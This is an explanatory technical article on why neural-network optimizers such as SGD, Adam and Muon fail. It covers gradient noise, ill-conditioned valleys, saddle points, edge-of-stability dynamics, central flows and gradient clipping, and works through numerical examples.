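# How cliffs, saddle points, plateaus and heavy-tailed noise make stochastic gradient optimizers fail

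## How stochastic gradient optimizers work and how they fail

Stochastic gradient optimizers train nearly all neural networks. A network has adjustable numbers called parameters, from two or three in a toy example to more than a trillion in the largest language models. Training searches for parameter values that make the network's errors on its training data small. The average error is called the training loss. The loss surface, or loss landscape, represents this loss as a height at each setting of the parameters. An optimizer is a rule that uses measurements of the local slope to decide how to change the parameters next. These measurements take little compute but are noisy, and some surface shapes and some kinds of noise make the optimizer fail.

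### Loss, gradient and noise

For N training examples the loss is

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓᵢ(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters and ℓᵢ is the error on example i. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss in each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, so an optimizer moves more or less the opposite way. An exact gradient requires a pass over all the data, which nobody can afford at every step, so the optimizer draws a small random batch of examples and averages the slopes on those alone. Gradient noise is the difference between this batch gradient and the gradient on all the data.

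A model with one parameter θ and four data points, 1, 2, 3 and 10, has error ½(θ − x)² on each point x. The gradient is θ − x for one point and θ − 4 for the full loss, which is the average of the four errors, so the minimum is at the mean of the data, θ = 4. At θ = 6 the true gradient is 2. A batch of one example gives 5, 4, 3 or −4, so the noise is 3, 2, 1 or −6. The noise averages to zero, but the gradient has the wrong sign in one draw out of four. With batches of two different examples, the noise is at most 2.5 in either direction. At the minimum, the true gradient is zero but the noise is as large as before, so the parameter keeps moving.

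Theorists usually assume that gradient noise averages to zero and has bounded variance (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Evolution of Optimization Methods*). In heavy-tailed noise, outliers like the 10 above are so frequent that the variance may be infinite, which would violate the bounded-variance assumption.

### The update rules

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple of the batch gradient g from the parameters:

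θ ← θ − ηg.

The learning rate η scales each update. In the example, with η = 0.1 and θ = 6, drawing the data point 1 moves θ to 5.5, while drawing 10 instead moves it to 6.4, away from the minimum.

SGD with momentum replaces the latest gradient by a running average m, which smooths out some of the noise:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g,  θ ← θ − ηm.

Such an average reaches back roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, so β = 0.9 means about ten. (Some software leaves out the factor 1 − β, which makes the steps ten times longer at the same η.)

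Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. *Adam* (2014), the paper in which Kingma and Ba introduced the method, describes them as estimates of the gradient's mean and of its mean square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

Adam is a preconditioned method because it uses the second-moment estimate v to rescale each parameter's step by its own factor, 1/(√v̂ + ε). Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and a β₂ between 0.95 and 0.999. The constant ε prevents division by zero and is often 10⁻⁸, according to *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022). The hats mark a correction to the two averages, which start at zero and are therefore too small early in training. At step t, Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. At the first step this gives m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so every parameter moves by almost exactly η regardless of the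 size of its gradient. Without the correction, that step would be about 3.2 times as long with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. AdamW, the version most people use, also shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step.

Sign descent discards the size of the gradient altogether:

θ ← θ − η · sign(g).

Adam is closely related to sign gradient descent. When β₁, β₂ and ε are zero, its step becomes ηg/√(g²), which is η times the sign of g. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, give this resemblance as one possible explanation for why AdamW works.

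Muon applies a similar idea to a whole weight matrix. The singular values of the momentum matrix measure how strongly it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. Muon sets all of these values to approximately one and keeps the directions. For example, a diagonal momentum matrix with entries 100 and 0.01 becomes one with entries 1 and 1. The original version does this with five rounds of matrix multiplication, called the Newton-Schulz iteration.

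### Steps that depend on the size of the gradient and steps that do not

If the gradient of one parameter has held the same value for a long time and η = 0.01, the next step has the following length.

| Optimizer | gradient 0.001 | gradient 1 | gradient 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Adam | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sign descent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
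| Muon, on a 1×1 matrix | about 0.01 | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

SGD takes small steps where the loss surface is nearly flat and large ones where it is steep. Sign descent and Muon take normalized steps, whose length does not depend on the size of the gradient. Gradient clipping shrinks only gradients whose norm exceeds a threshold, so SGD with clipping behaves partly like each.

Adam behaves like a normalized method only while the gradient is steady. Its step depends on the current gradient relative to recent ones, and its two averages, m and v, decay at different rates. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a gradient that jumps from 1 to 1000 produces a first step of about 3.2η, whereas SGD's step would grow a thousandfold. A drop from 1 to 0.001 causes a longer-lasting problem. After a hundred steps, m has fallen to about 0.001 while √v is still 0.95, so Adam's steps are about a thousandth of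 their normal size, and the old gradients dominate v for nearly 14,000 steps.

Normalization can also bias the result, because a sign step gives an outlier the same weight as an ordinary example. With the four data points above and batches of one, sign descent at θ = 4 moves down three times for every time it moves up, on average. It drifts away from the mean and balances only between 2 and 3, at the median. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) proves a similar result for Muon. On a one-parameter squared error with skewed data, Muon fails to converge to the minimum for almost every batch size, even as the number of steps goes to infinity. An accompanying bound on the mean squared error, a constant times (1/M + η) for batch size M, shows that larger batches shrink the bias. Plain SGD does not have the 1/M term.

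### What people use in 2026

Adam and AdamW were the standard optimizers for about a decade, but Muon, introduced in 2024, has now overtaken them among the leading published models. Hernanz (2026) reports in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* that most of the leading open mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, use Muon to train their weight matrices. Hernanz lists DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as examples. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a recent exception that uses AdamW. Do and colleagues also report that, among language models whose makers disclose the optimizer, Muon and its variants are over-represented among the highest scorers.

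Models described as trained with Muon nearly always use another optimizer for some of their parameters. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using Muon for most parameters and AdamW for the embeddings, the prediction head and the normalization weights. Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), applies Muon separately to each attention head and uses a third update rule for the embeddings and the prediction head, but keeps AdamW for normalization weights, biases and scaling factors. Adam's weaknesses therefore still matter in models nominally trained with a different optimizer.

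Muon is not always better than AdamW either. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two on two small language models and two vision models. Muon reached the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons when both optimizers used the same amount of data. For the same wall-clock time, however, AdamW did better on the language models, because the reference implementation of Muon spent over half of the training time on the optimizer call. This ranking comes from unoptimized code on a single accelerator, so it is weak evidence of how the two would rank on a large cluster. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026), which reviews work up to August 2026, concludes that no method replaces AdamW in every context.

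SGD is now used mainly in computer vision, where Semenov and colleagues describe its results as often comparable to AdamW's. Zhang and colleagues saw training collapse when they used SGD on language models, and they attribute this to the loss surface, whose curvature differs greatly between directions.

### Curvature: a bowl, a valley and a saddle

The gradient describes the slope of the loss at a point, and the Hessian H describes how that slope changes nearby. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column per parameter. Its eigenvectors are the directions u for which Hu = λu. A short move along u changes the gradient only along u, at the rate λ, so the eigenvalue λ is the curvature in that direction. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is called the condition number.

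Two parameters, x and y, are enough to show the main cases. If the loss is ½(ax² + by²), the eigenvalues are a and b, and a step of noiseless gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηa and y by 1 − ηb.

When a = b = 1, the bowl is round. With η = 0.1, each step shrinks both coordinates by a tenth, so the optimizer moves straight toward the bottom.

A valley with curvature a = 100 along x and b = 1 along y has a condition number of 100. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, plain gradient descent brings x to zero in one step, while y shrinks by 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. Raising η to 0.03 speeds up y but multiplies x by −2 at each step, so x goes from 1 to −2, 4, −8 and so on. It diverges because the curvature along x exceeds the stability threshold of 2/η, which is about 67 here.

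With a = 1 and b = −1, the origin is a saddle point. The gradient there is zero, but the loss rises along x and falls along y. With η = 0.1, an optimizer that starts at y = 0.001 needs 73 steps to reach y = 1, and one that starts at y = 0 stays there unless noise pushes it off. A convex surface has no saddles of this sort because its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues anywhere. The loss surfaces of deep networks are not convex, and Zhang and colleagues describe saddle points on them as far more common than local minima.

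### Divergence, stalling and variability

An optimizer diverges when the loss grows, as in the valley with η = 0.03. Sometimes the loss grows until the numbers overflow. An optimizer stalls when the loss stays far above what is attainable because the steps are too short or cancel one another out. The random seed fixes the initial parameters and the order of the batches, and an optimizer's results are variable when runs that differ only in the seed end at very different losses.

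Schaul, Antonoglou and Silver (2013) measured these failures in *Unit Tests for Stochastic Optimization*, using a collection of tiny artificial problems with one known difficulty each. They ran each optimizer for 100 steps with ten seeds and rescaled the final loss so that 0 means no progress and 1 means as much progress as SGD with its best fixed learning rate. If the loss starts at 10 and the best SGD run reaches 2, an optimizer that ends at 9.5 scores 0.06. Negative scores count as divergence. A median below 0.1 counts as insufficient progress, and an optimizer with a better median still counts as highly variable if at least a quarter of its runs fall below 0.1. Because scores are relative to SGD, an optimizer that barely reduces the loss can still score well on a problem where SGD does no better.

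In practice the failures can look different from these definitions. A normalized step cannot grow exponentially the way x did in the valley. In a simple bowl, sign descent with too large a learning rate bounces back and forth at a distance of about η from the minimum, so the loss stops falling. Divergence can also happen late in training. When Semenov and colleagues extended the training of a 124-million-parameter model, the Sophia optimizer, which rescales steps by an estimate of curvature, diverged shortly after step 130,000. Variability is the hardest failure to observe at scale because measuring it takes several complete runs. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), for instance, reports three seeds for GPT-2 but only one for the larger GPT-2 Medium, for lack of computing power.

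### Why local features are worth studying, and what they leave out

Adam computes each update from the current gradient, two running averages, a step count and a few constants, so two surfaces that produce the same recent gradients produce the same next step, however different they are elsewhere. Schaul and colleagues built their tests on the assumption that optimizers act locally in this way. They argue that anything else would take too much computation, and that discarding old information also reduces the influence of the starting point and lets the optimizer follow an objective that changes during training. To a first approximation, a long run is a sequence of small problems (a slope, a valley, a cliff where the slope suddenly steepens, a plateau where it almost vanishes), and an optimizer that fails on one of them in isolation is unlikely to be robust over the whole run.

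Such features can occur even in small networks. The same paper describes an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with only two parameters. Its loss surface contains a saddle point, a plateau, a cliff and a slanting valley.

The approximation is least accurate where one feature meets the next, because an optimizer carries its running averages from one into the other. A plateau just after a cliff is therefore harder for Adam than a plateau alone, as the 14,000-step recovery above suggests. Some newer methods also use much older gradients. AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam described by Xu, adds a second, much slower momentum average because gradients from tens of thousands of steps ago can still be useful.

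Local tests also don't show where a successful descent ends. A large network has many parameter settings with low training loss, and these can differ in generalization, which is how well the network does on data it did not train on. The choice of optimizer influences which setting training finds. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* compared pretrained models on text with artificial typos and after fine-tuning on instructions, and found that Muon did better on both. But in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), which optimizer did better depended on how much data the model had seen in pretraining. That study took the model with the lowest held-out loss from each optimizer, at sizes from 30 to 600 million parameters, fine-tuned it, and weighed what it learned against what it forgot.

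## Curvature that is too steep, too flat or badly aligned

In the valley with curvatures 100 and 1, gradient descent diverged at η = 0.03 because the steeper curvature exceeded the stability threshold, 2/η. Each noiseless step multiplies the error along a direction with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, because the gradient there is λ times the error. When ηλ is below 1, the error shrinks smoothly. When ηλ is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the parameter jumps back and forth across the minimum but still gets closer to it. When ηλ is above 2, each jump lands farther from the minimum than the one before.

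On such a surface, a single direction above the threshold is enough to make gradient descent diverge. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bowl with curvatures 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, and both errors shrink. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the loss grows without limit even though the flatter direction converges slightly faster.

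### A steep direction slows down the flat ones

Low curvature is a problem only when a steeper direction shares the same learning rate. If the only curvature were 0.01, a learning rate of 100 would reach the minimum in one step. If another direction has curvature 100, that learning rate multiplies the error there by −9,999 per step, so η has to stay below 0.02. At η = 0.01, the steep direction reaches its minimum in one step, but the error in the flat direction is multiplied by 0.9999 per step. It takes 6,932 steps to halve and 46,050 to fall to 1% of its starting value.

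The condition number κ of this surface is 100/0.01 = 10,000. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, gives the best fixed learning rate as 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest curvatures. With this rate, each step multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). Here that factor is 0.9998, so reducing the error a hundredfold still takes about 23,000 steps (2.3κ), because perfect tuning only halves the number of steps.

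Momentum converges much faster. With ideal settings, the factor becomes (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), which is about 0.98 here. Once the initial swings have passed, a hundredfold reduction takes about 230 steps, or 2.3√κ. The ideal settings are β ≈ 0.96 and η = 1, and this η is fifty times the limit for plain gradient descent.

Such long steps are possible because momentum averages the gradients. At the threshold, the gradient in the steep direction flips its sign at every step, and the running average of g, −g, g, −g settles at a size of g(1 − β)/(1 + β). With β = 0.9 that is g/19, so the curvature can be 19 times larger before the swings start to grow. The threshold becomes

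2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η),

or 38/η at β = 0.9. The Nesterov version of momentum, which gives the latest gradient extra weight, has a lower threshold of 13.6/η.

On a quadratic, momentum can at best improve the dependence on κ to √κ, and doing so requires knowing the largest and smallest curvatures. Momentum doesn't change κ, so when κ is a million, √κ is still a thousand.

### What per-parameter rescaling can and cannot repair

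Adam gives each parameter its own step length to reduce κ directly. If the second-moment estimate changes slowly, the divisors √v̂ + ε are roughly constant over a short stretch of training. Podorozhny puts them on the diagonal of a matrix D and shows that Adam without momentum is then the same as gradient descent in stretched coordinates, with D^(−1/2)HD^(−1/2) in place of the Hessian H. This preconditioned Hessian has entries Hᵢⱼ/√(DᵢDⱼ), and its condition number determines how fast Adam converges.

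Whether rescaling helps depends on the direction in which the valley runs. The following two Hessians, written row by row, both have curvatures 100 and 0.01:

H₁ = (100, 0; 0, 0.01)

H₂ = (50.005, 49.995; 49.995, 50.005)

H₁ is steep along the first parameter and flat along the second. Dividing by the diagonal turns H₁ into the identity matrix, so κ drops from 10,000 to 1 and the valley becomes a round bowl.

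H₂ is the same valley rotated by 45 degrees. The loss is steep when both parameters increase together and flat when one increases as the other decreases. Both parameters contribute equally to each direction, so the two diagonal entries are equal. Dividing by them shrinks both curvatures by the same factor and leaves κ at 10,000. Unequal scales would increase κ. For any 2×2 symmetric positive definite matrix, the squared trace divided by the determinant equals κ + 2 + 1/κ, which grows with κ, and for rescaled versions of H₂ this ratio is smallest when the two scales are equal.

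Adam uses the size of recent gradients as a substitute for the diagonal of the Hessian. On H₁ this works perfectly if both parameters are equally far from the minimum, because the gradients then have the same ratio as the curvatures. If the steep parameter is a hundred times closer, the gradients are 1 and 0.01 instead of 100 and 0.01, and the preconditioned Hessian has a condition number of 100. On H₂ a gradient along either the steep or the flat direction has two components of equal size, so Adam gives both parameters the same scale and leaves the condition number unchanged.

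For more than two parameters, a theorem by van der Sluis, which Podorozhny uses, limits how far any per-parameter rescaling can lower the condition number. It applies to symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues and at most m nonzero entries per row. If dividing such a matrix by its diagonal gives a condition number κ_J, then every other diagonal scaling leaves a condition number of at least κ_J/m. For H₂, with m = 2, the theorem gives a lower bound of 5,000, half the true value. If κ_J were a million and each row had at most ten nonzero entries, no diagonal scaling could bring the condition number below 100,000. Lowering it further would require a method that accounts for interactions between parameters, such as one that rescales blocks of them together.

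The certificate is much weaker for a large network. If all 124 million parameters of a small language model interact, m is 124 million, and the theorem excludes nothing of interest unless κ_J is larger than that. The theorem also does not allow negative eigenvalues, and network Hessians usually have some. Adam's scales come from gradients, so a poor condition number under Adam does not prove that every per-parameter method would fail. Podorozhny found that Adam's scaling reduced the condition number of several image-fitting networks by factors of 16 to 887, so real valleys can be at least partly aligned with the parameters.

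### The edge of stability

The curvature of a quadratic never changes, so a learning rate is either safe on it or not. The descent lemma extends this idea to other losses. If the sharpness is at most ℓ everywhere, a step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least

½η(2 − ηℓ)‖∇L‖².

This guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/ℓ and vanishes at η = 2/ℓ. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, say the lemma is often used to choose learning rates, by finding the sharpness and keeping η below 2 divided by the sharpness.

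Neural networks routinely break this rule. In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step and so has no gradient noise. One small fully connected network learned to classify 5,000 images at η = 0.01, for which the threshold is 200. Its sharpness rose steadily until it crossed 200. The parameters then began to swing along the steepest direction, farther each time, exactly as on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But the run did not diverge. The loss resumed falling, unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold.

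The steady climb in sharpness is called progressive sharpening, and the regime that follows is called the edge of stability. The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on text, with and without batch normalization. It is weaker in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness often drops near the end of training. Nobody has fully explained why sharpness climbs.

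The learning rate sets the ceiling on sharpness. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new threshold of 300.

### Why the swings do not grow forever

Damian and colleagues explained the missing divergence with a cubic term in the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. A toy loss with two parameters is enough to show the effect:

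L(x, y) = ½yx² − y.

The curvature along x is y itself. The term −y makes the loss fall as y grows, so gradient descent keeps increasing the curvature, as in progressive sharpening. One step gives

x ← (1 − ηy)x,  y ← y + η(1 − ½x²).

At η = 0.1 the threshold is y = 20. Starting from x = 0.1 and y = 20, one cycle runs as follows.

| Step | Curvature y | Size of the swing, \|x\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.10 |
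| 15 | 21.5 | 0.27 |
| 25 | 22.2 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 19.8 | 4.6 |
| 38 | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 16.7 | 0.44 |

For the first 25 steps, the curvature rises and the swings grow. Once |x| passes √2, ½x² exceeds 1 and each step lowers the curvature. It falls below 20, the swings shrink, and the curvature begins to rise again. If the curvature had stayed at 22, |x| would have grown by a factor of 1.2 per step without end.

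In a network, the swing along the steepest direction likewise adds a push toward lower sharpness, proportional to the square of the swing. Meanwhile, the loss keeps falling along the many directions with no swing. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the run stays close to the path of a method that minimizes the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof covers only one unstable direction at a time. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) reproduces the same feedback with three coupled equations, for the center, direction and size of the swing. In that model, loss spikes occur at the onset of the regime because a tiny swing takes time to grow before it can lower the sharpness.

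### Central flows

When several directions swing at once, their interactions are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore model only the path averaged over the swings. With one unstable direction, this central flow is

dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the mean squared size of the swing. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness at 2/η, and the central flow uses that value. In the toy loss it is σ² = 2, with y resting at 20.

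Along this averaged path the loss always falls. The measured loss is higher and more jagged because the actual parameters lie on the valley walls on either side of the path. The equation also separates two effects of the learning rate. A larger η moves the parameters faster, but it also confines them to a region with lower sharpness, where the achievable decrease in loss per unit of time may be smaller. In the full-batch experiments, the first effect usually outweighed the second, provided that training did not diverge.

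The derivation is informal, but on six kinds of network, including a transformer and a vision transformer, the flow predicted the path through parameter space, the size of the swings and the smoothed loss. It became less accurate at large learning rates and after large spikes. All of these networks were small and trained on full batches, because the flow takes a lot of compute to calculate.

### Adam's version of the edge

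Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found the same regime in full-batch Adam. The preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian, settled near the momentum threshold 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), or 38/η at β₁ = 0.9. This held across a range of learning rates and for β₂ from 0.9 to 0.999. With eight other adaptive methods, including AdamW, it settled near each method's own threshold.

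Preconditioning gives Adam a second way to become unstable. At η = 0.001, Adam is unstable when the preconditioned curvature exceeds 38,000. A parameter with curvature 100 and √v̂ = 0.01 has a preconditioned curvature of 10,000, which is below the threshold. If its gradients shrink until √v̂ is 0.002, the preconditioned curvature rises to 50,000 and Adam becomes unstable, even though the loss surface has not changed.

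Adam also has a second way to recover, because the large gradients produced by the swings raise v and shorten the steps. Plain gradient descent can recover only by moving to a flatter region, whereas Adam can stay where it is or even move into a steeper one. In the 2022 experiments, the ordinary sharpness kept rising long after the preconditioned sharpness had leveled off, mostly when η or β₂ was small. At comparable training speed, Adam ended at much sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum.

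The central-flow paper explains how this feedback makes Adam's step lengths depend on curvature, even though Adam uses only gradients. The analysis covers RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. At the edge, the curvature determines the size of the swings, which in turn determines v. When η is large, the resulting per-parameter step lengths are close to the stable set with the highest harmonic mean. For H₁ that set is 0.02 and 200, so each parameter moves at its own limit. For H₂ it is 0.02 and 0.02. At smaller learning rates, an additional term pulls the step lengths away from this optimum and slows training. RMSProp also drifts toward flatter regions, where it can take longer steps, and in simulations without this drift the loss fell more slowly in the long run.

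### What the work of 2026 adds

In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) extended central flows to heavy-ball momentum, Adam and AdamW, and the extended flows tracked real full-batch runs from the stable phase into the edge of stability. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that Adam may tolerate a badly chosen learning rate so well because its stability threshold is high. Momentum raises this threshold 19-fold at β₁ = 0.9, and the preconditioner can compensate for further increases in sharpness.

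Other results cast doubt on whether the largest eigenvalue is the right thing to measure. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained one five-layer network with 13 full-batch optimizers and compared the measured edge with the predicted threshold. Adam's median was 0.96 times the prediction. Plain gradient descent went from 0.90 times at the smallest learning rate to 1.62 times at the largest, and AdaGrad, which divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, reached 21 times. Lee and Lee propose measuring the curvature along the step the optimizer actually takes. Their ratio stays near or below 1 for every optimizer, but this is partly true by definition, since the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when a step that points downhill raises the loss, so it is better suited to diagnosing a run than to predicting one.

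Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They average the preconditioned curvatures, weighting each direction by its share of the preconditioned gradient, and call the result the active curvature. A very steep direction that has no gradient therefore does not affect the average. In their experiments, the active curvature stayed close to the threshold even when the preconditioned sharpness was well above it, as happened mostly in runs without momentum. For a quadratic with a single curved direction, they proved that Adam at its default settings cannot stay more than about half a percent below the threshold forever. With momentum, the error can sometimes keep shrinking even above the threshold.

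Fong and Yang also predicted that successive gradients near the edge would point in almost opposite directions, because the multiplier there is close to −1. They observed this in networks up to the size of GPT-2 Medium. Averaging the parameters over recent steps, which cancels much of this oscillation, made the loss curves smoother and often lower.

### Small batches

Almost all of these results are for full-batch training. With minibatch SGD, the sharpness follows no such simple rule. It often never settles and tends to be lower when batches are small or the learning rate is large. Adam behaves similarly. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet in 2022, the preconditioned sharpness almost reached the full-batch threshold with the largest batches and stayed further below it with smaller ones.

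Noise can lower the threshold. Suppose half of the batches have curvature 2λ along some direction and the other half have none, so the average is λ. Each step then multiplies the error along that direction by either 1 − 2ηλ or 1. The mean of the squared multipliers, ½(1 + (1 − 2ηλ)²), is below 1 only if λ is below 1/η, so the typical error starts to grow at half the full-batch threshold.

In 2024 work on minibatch SGD, which Regis and Chewi cite, Andreyev and Beneventano proposed measuring the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient. They found that this curvature settles near 2/η. The example is consistent with this, since the curvature there equals 2λ, which reaches 2/η when λ reaches 1/η.

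### What is left of the textbook rule

The rule that η must stay below 2 divided by the sharpness assumes that the sharpness is fixed. In a network, the sharpness depends on η, because training raises it until it reaches 2/η. Measuring the sharpness at the start of a run therefore does not give the limit on η for the rest of the run.

Obeying the rule throughout can also make training much slower. For one image classifier, a VGG network, Cohen and colleagues calculated in 2021 that the sharpness would rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6 if nothing limited it. To remain stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, it took 329. They also tested the textbook optimum, which resets η to 1 divided by the current sharpness at every step. The loss fell at each step, but a fixed learning rate based on the initial sharpness did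 much better, even though the loss often rose.

The threshold still marks where the swings begin, and on a true quadratic it is exact. Beyond it, training avoids divergence only if the sharpness or the preconditioner adjusts quickly enough, which no theorem guarantees for a real network. In the 2022 study, two translation transformers differed only in the placement of their normalization layers. As the learning rate warmed up over 40,000 steps, the preconditioned sharpness of both followed the falling threshold of 38/η. One trained successfully, while the other failed late in the warmup, when its loss and preconditioned sharpness both spiked.

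## Cliffs and gradient clipping

At a cliff, the slope of the loss abruptly becomes many times steeper, and a learning rate that worked just before is far too large. Recurrent networks are the classic source of cliffs. They read a sequence one element at a time and apply the same weights at every step, so the effect of a small change in a weight compounds.

The smallest such network has one weight w and no input. It starts from the number 1 and multiplies it by w fifty times. If the output should be 0.05, the loss is

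L(w) = ½(w⁵⁰ − 0.05)².

| w | Output w⁵⁰ | Gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | −0.013 | −0.6 |
| 0.9418 (minimum) | 0.05 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 47.5 | 4,828 |
| 1.0237 | 3.2 | 500 | 48,800 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 626,000 | 56 million |

Suppose SGD with η = 0.1 arrives at w = 1.0237, where the gradient is 500. The minimum is only 0.08 away, but SGD takes a step of length 50 and lands near w = −49. The output there is above 10⁸⁴, which overflows 32-bit arithmetic and ends the run.

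*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) derives the conditions for vanishing and exploding gradients in a full network, where a matrix W replaces w. The effect of an early state on a late one is a product of matrices, one per time step. Without a nonlinearity, this product shrinks exponentially with sequence length if the largest eigenvalue of W is below 1 in absolute value, and it can explode only if that eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value. With an activation function whose slope is at most γ, gradients are certain to vanish if W stretches every vector by a factor of less than 1/γ, which is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid.

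In the one-weight model, when the gradient explodes, the curvature does too. Pascanu and colleagues hypothesized that this also happens in larger networks, and that the loss surface then has a valley with a steep wall and a wide, gentle region beside it. An SGD step from the wall crosses the valley and may leave it. A shorter step in the same direction ends in the gentle region, where ordinary descent can continue.

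### The clipping formula

Norm clipping limits the gradient g to a maximum length c:

clip(g) = min(1, c/‖g‖) · g,  θ ← θ − η · clip(g).

No step can then be longer than ηc. With c = 1, the step from w = 1.0237 has length 0.1 instead of 50 and ends at 0.9237, slightly past the minimum. All later gradients are below the threshold, and after seven more steps w is 0.9414.

Mikolov had used an older variant, clipping by value, which clips each entry separately. The difference matters when one entry is much larger than the others. Norm clipping at 1 turns the gradient (500, 1) into about (1, 0.002), which keeps its direction but almost erases the second entry. Clipping by value at 1 turns it into (1, 1), so the second entry is unchanged but the gradient points in a different direction.

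Pascanu and colleagues found that norm clipping lowered a recurrent network's test error on character-level language modeling from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. On one collection of music, it lowered the training error from 8.25 to 6.54 and the test error from 7.11 to 7.00. Training error generally fell along with test error, which suggests that clipping solves an optimization problem and doesn't merely prevent overfitting. Pascanu and colleagues recommend choosing c by looking at the average gradient norm over many updates, and found the results fairly insensitive to its exact value.

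Adam needs clipping for a different reason, since a jump in the gradient from 1 to 1000 only about triples its next step. But that single gradient also raises the second-moment estimate v from 1 to about 1,000, which shortens later steps. With β₂ = 0.999, Adam takes some 5,800 steps to return to half its normal step length. Clipping the gradient at 1 before it enters the averages leaves v at 1. Clipping affects Adam mainly by shrinking some gradients relative to those at nearby steps. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor has almost no effect, because the factor cancels in m̂/√v̂.

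### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, gave a theoretical reason why clipping can also make training faster. The descent lemma assumes a fixed upper limit on the curvature everywhere. They replaced this limit with one that rises with the gradient:

‖H(θ)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇L(θ)‖,

where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in absolute value. A function that satisfies this for some constants is (L₀, L₁)-smooth. The fifty-step model satisfies it with L₀ = 85 and L₁ = 100. In the last three rows of its table, the curvature is 102, 98 and 90 times the gradient, although the gradient itself grows more than ten-thousandfold.

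The argument for clipping starts from a point where the gradient has norm G. By limiting the curvature, the condition also limits how quickly the gradient can grow. Within a distance of 1/L₁, its norm stays below 4(G + L₀/L₁), and putting this into the condition bounds the curvature along the way by 5L₀ + 4L₁G. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore lowers the loss by at least

ηG² − ½(5L₀ + 4L₁G)η²G².

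This is at least ½ηG² as long as η is no larger than 1/(5L₀ + 4L₁G). When the gradient is small, this limit on η is nearly constant, close to 1/(5L₀), and plain gradient descent works well. When the gradient is large, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/G, so the step length ηG levels off near 1/(4L₁). Clipping similarly keeps the learning rate constant below the threshold and the step length constant above it. Normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its norm plus a constant, moves smoothly between these two behaviors. With matching constants, its steps differ from clipped ones by at most a factor of two.

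A fixed learning rate has to be small enough for the largest gradient M that might occur in the run, which can be at the start. If the fifty-step model starts at w = 1.1, M is 626,000. A first step longer than 2.2 would end beyond −1.1, where the surface is even steeper, so η must be below 3.5 × 10⁻⁶. Near the minimum, gradient descent at this rate needs 28,000 steps to halve the remaining error. Clipped descent from the same start, with η = 0.1 and c = 1, reaches 0.9414 in two clipped steps and 19 ordinary ones.

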